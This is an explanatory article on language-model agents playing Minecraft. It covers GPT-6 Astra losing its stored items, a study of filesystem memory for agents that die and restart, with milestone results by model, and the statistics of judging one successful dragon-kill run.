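The model's six blaze rods could make enough powder for twelve Eyes of Ender, the number DeepMind's team placed in its portal, but its three pearls were enough for only three. It had still collected the kinds of item that mark the seventh and eighth of that team's thirteen milestones, and had done so without Mineflayer's list of blocks.

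The model put its valuable items in a chest near its bed. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed. The model lost its items and its respawn point, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. It discovered the loss only later, and then spent several hours farming potatoes.

Items in a chest are normally safe if the player dies, but not if the chest is destroyed. Because GPT-6 Astra kept everything in one place, a single explosion was enough to undo days of progress. DeepMind's agents also lost valuable items, but their teammates could notice a loss and act within minutes, whereas GPT-6 Astra had no one to watch the chest while it was away.

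The model may have farmed potatoes because it needed food after losing everything, or it may have been stuck repeating a safe activity that kept producing something. Several news reports treated the farming as a sign of sadness or lost motivation. To tell whether the model was recovering or stuck, researchers would need to compare what it was trying to do with what would have helped it recover.

Reports differ on how long the test lasted. Tom's Hardware gives 141 hours, while Zazoom's *GPT-6 Astra gioca a Minecraft per 121 ore ma perde tutto* (2026) gives 121. PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) gives 21, which may be a misprint. Any estimate of speed depends on this figure, but all three accounts report that the model lost its stores.

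Vals AI wrote on September 15 that GPT-6 Astra had got further in Minecraft than any previous AI system. AI Bengineering's record of its dragon kill has the same date, but Vals AI's claim may still have been true of agents that play from the screen.

### Keeping notes from one life to the next

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, tested how much memory matters when an agent can't keep its items after dying. Each death erased the inventory and any changes to the world. The agent restarted in the same world and could keep its notes, so a mine's location remained useful even though the pickaxe was gone.

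Their agents saw the screen and used low-level actions such as attacking, moving and turning the camera. They also received their exact coordinates and inventory as text, and had helper commands for actions such as walking to a point. This setup is easier than full native control, but agents still had to find ore by seeing it or digging into it.

The new system, called MFM, stores three kinds of information:

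- a full record of what the agent saw and did
- a searchable index of when and where each event happened
- the agent's own notes, plans and reusable programs

An agent can search the index for an earlier visit to a cave, then open the original screenshot to check what was there. In one case, the agent had noted an animal to hunt for food. It enlarged the stored screenshot, found that the animal was a wolf rather than a sheep, and looked for food elsewhere.

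Su and colleagues compared MFM with three alternatives. One had no lasting memory, PRO-LONG kept a searchable text log, and VISTA kept screenshots that the agent could reopen by number. The researchers tested each with three language models on two tasks. The diamond task had ten milestones and a limit of 12,000 steps, and the dragon task had 24 milestones and a limit of 36,000. The table gives the number of milestones reached, averaged over three runs.

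| Memory | Model | Diamond task (of 10) | Dragon task (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| None | Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| None | GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Opus 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-6 Astra | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| VISTA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| VISTA | Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| VISTA | GPT-6 Astra | 9.7 | 12.7 |
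| MFM | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| MFM | Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| MFM | GPT-6 Astra | 10.0 | 16.0 |

Memory made more difference than the choice of model. On both tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with MFM scored well above GPT-6 Astra without memory. On the dragon task, GPT-6 Astra gained about twice as much from MFM as GPT-5.6 Sol did (9.7 milestones against 4.7). On the diamond task it gained less (3.7 against 5.7), but it started from a higher score and reached the maximum of ten.

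Extra time did little to help agents without memory. The diamond and dragon tasks start with the same nine milestones, and the dragon task allows three times as many steps. Without memory, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reached no more milestones on the dragon task than on the diamond task. With MFM, GPT-6 Astra went from 10 milestones to 16.

The sixteenth milestone is picking up netherrack, the common rock of the Nether. GPT-6 Astra with MFM therefore made diamond tools, mined obsidian and entered the Nether, but never killed a blaze in these runs. The same model got further in Vals AI's test, where it had much more time.

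The dragon task allowed only 30 minutes of game time, but DeepMind's team took 1 hour 42 minutes just to open its portal. These times aren't directly comparable, because DeepMind's game kept running while the agents were thinking, whereas a 30-minute run of the dragon task could take up to 14 hours in real time. All 48 dragon runs, including those that tested MFM with parts removed, ran out of steps without killing the dragon.

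GPT-6 Astra with MFM reached 16 milestones in all three runs, while the three VISTA runs averaged 12.7. If the two systems were equally good, MFM would have about a 5% chance of producing the three best of the six runs. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but three runs per system are too few to measure its size precisely.

### What the agents remembered

A separate experiment tested whether new agents did better with notes from an earlier agent that had explored the same world. Each new agent had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold. Agents without notes succeeded in one of 12 attempts, while those with the full notes succeeded in 11 of 12.

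The notes helped mainly because they contained the location of the ore. Agents whose notes ended before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with no notes. They already knew they needed to find it, and general information about the area wasn't enough to help. This agrees with evidence from other screen-based agents that many failures at iron and diamond happen because agents can't find the ore, rather than because they don't know the technology tree.

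Agents also saved time by turning successful actions into programs. In one run, GPT-6 Astra dug a staircase by hand, then wrote a program for cutting one step and used it 60 times. Another program mined a small section of wall and uncovered the agent's first diamond ore on its 27th use. The agent kept its programs from one life to the next, but it stopped using one after tracing a death in lava to it.

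Removing this ability from GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its dragon score from 10.7 milestones to 9.0, the same as its score with VISTA. In a test on three shorter tasks, saved programs cut the average number of steps by 30% for making a shield, 26% for cooking meat and 7% for climbing out of a deep hole. Stored skills can therefore help an agent reach later milestones by leaving it more time, even if they don't improve its plan.

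A model's score on one test gives little idea of how far it can get on another. Claude Opus 5 reached an average of 10.3 of the 24 milestones with MFM, but killed the dragon when AI Bengineering gave it high-level tools. The two tests also had different time limits and rules after death, so the difference can't be attributed to the tools alone.

### One completed run and a success rate

DeepMind's run shows that its team can complete the whole sequence, but not how often the team would succeed. Faldor and colleagues say it was their first launch, so they didn't pick it from a series of failures. But one success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate. With 30 successes in 30 attempts, the lower end would be only 88%.

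More runs would be expensive but possible. At the introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon, the four players used about $520 of computing by the time the dragon died. Thirty runs of the same length would cost about $15,600 and take 34 days if done one after another. The new runs could also use different worlds. In the published run, the agents found 55 blocks of lava in a village near the start, which helped them build the portal, and another world might not have that lava.

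The success rate would also depend on the time limit. DeepMind's run would count as a failure under a 24-hour limit, and it would fail the iron tier of the 67-goal suite, which allows ten minutes, because the agents made their first iron tool after 14 minutes. Failing the iron tier would be weak evidence about their ability, since they were working towards a different goal and the clock ran while they were thinking.

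For long runs, the share that have reached each milestone by a given time would be more informative than a single success rate. If ten teams played for 48 hours, researchers could plot how many had made iron tools within ten minutes, built a portal within two hours, and killed the dragon within one or two days. They would count a team still playing at the end as unfinished at 48 hours, separately from teams that had given up or could no longer make progress.

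A long run also contains detail that a success rate leaves out. The 2,783 programs and 605 deaths show how the agents respond to failure. But these events aren't independent, because the same four agents played in the same world, and a mistaken belief about the dragon could affect dozens of attempts in a row. A thousand programs from one run are therefore weaker evidence about general reliability than a thousand from many separate runs.

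An agent can also make many mistakes and still finish. Letting agents continue after a death measures how well they recover, and ending the run at the first death would instead measure how well they avoid mistakes. Running the same team under both rules would show how much of its success depends on being allowed to recover.
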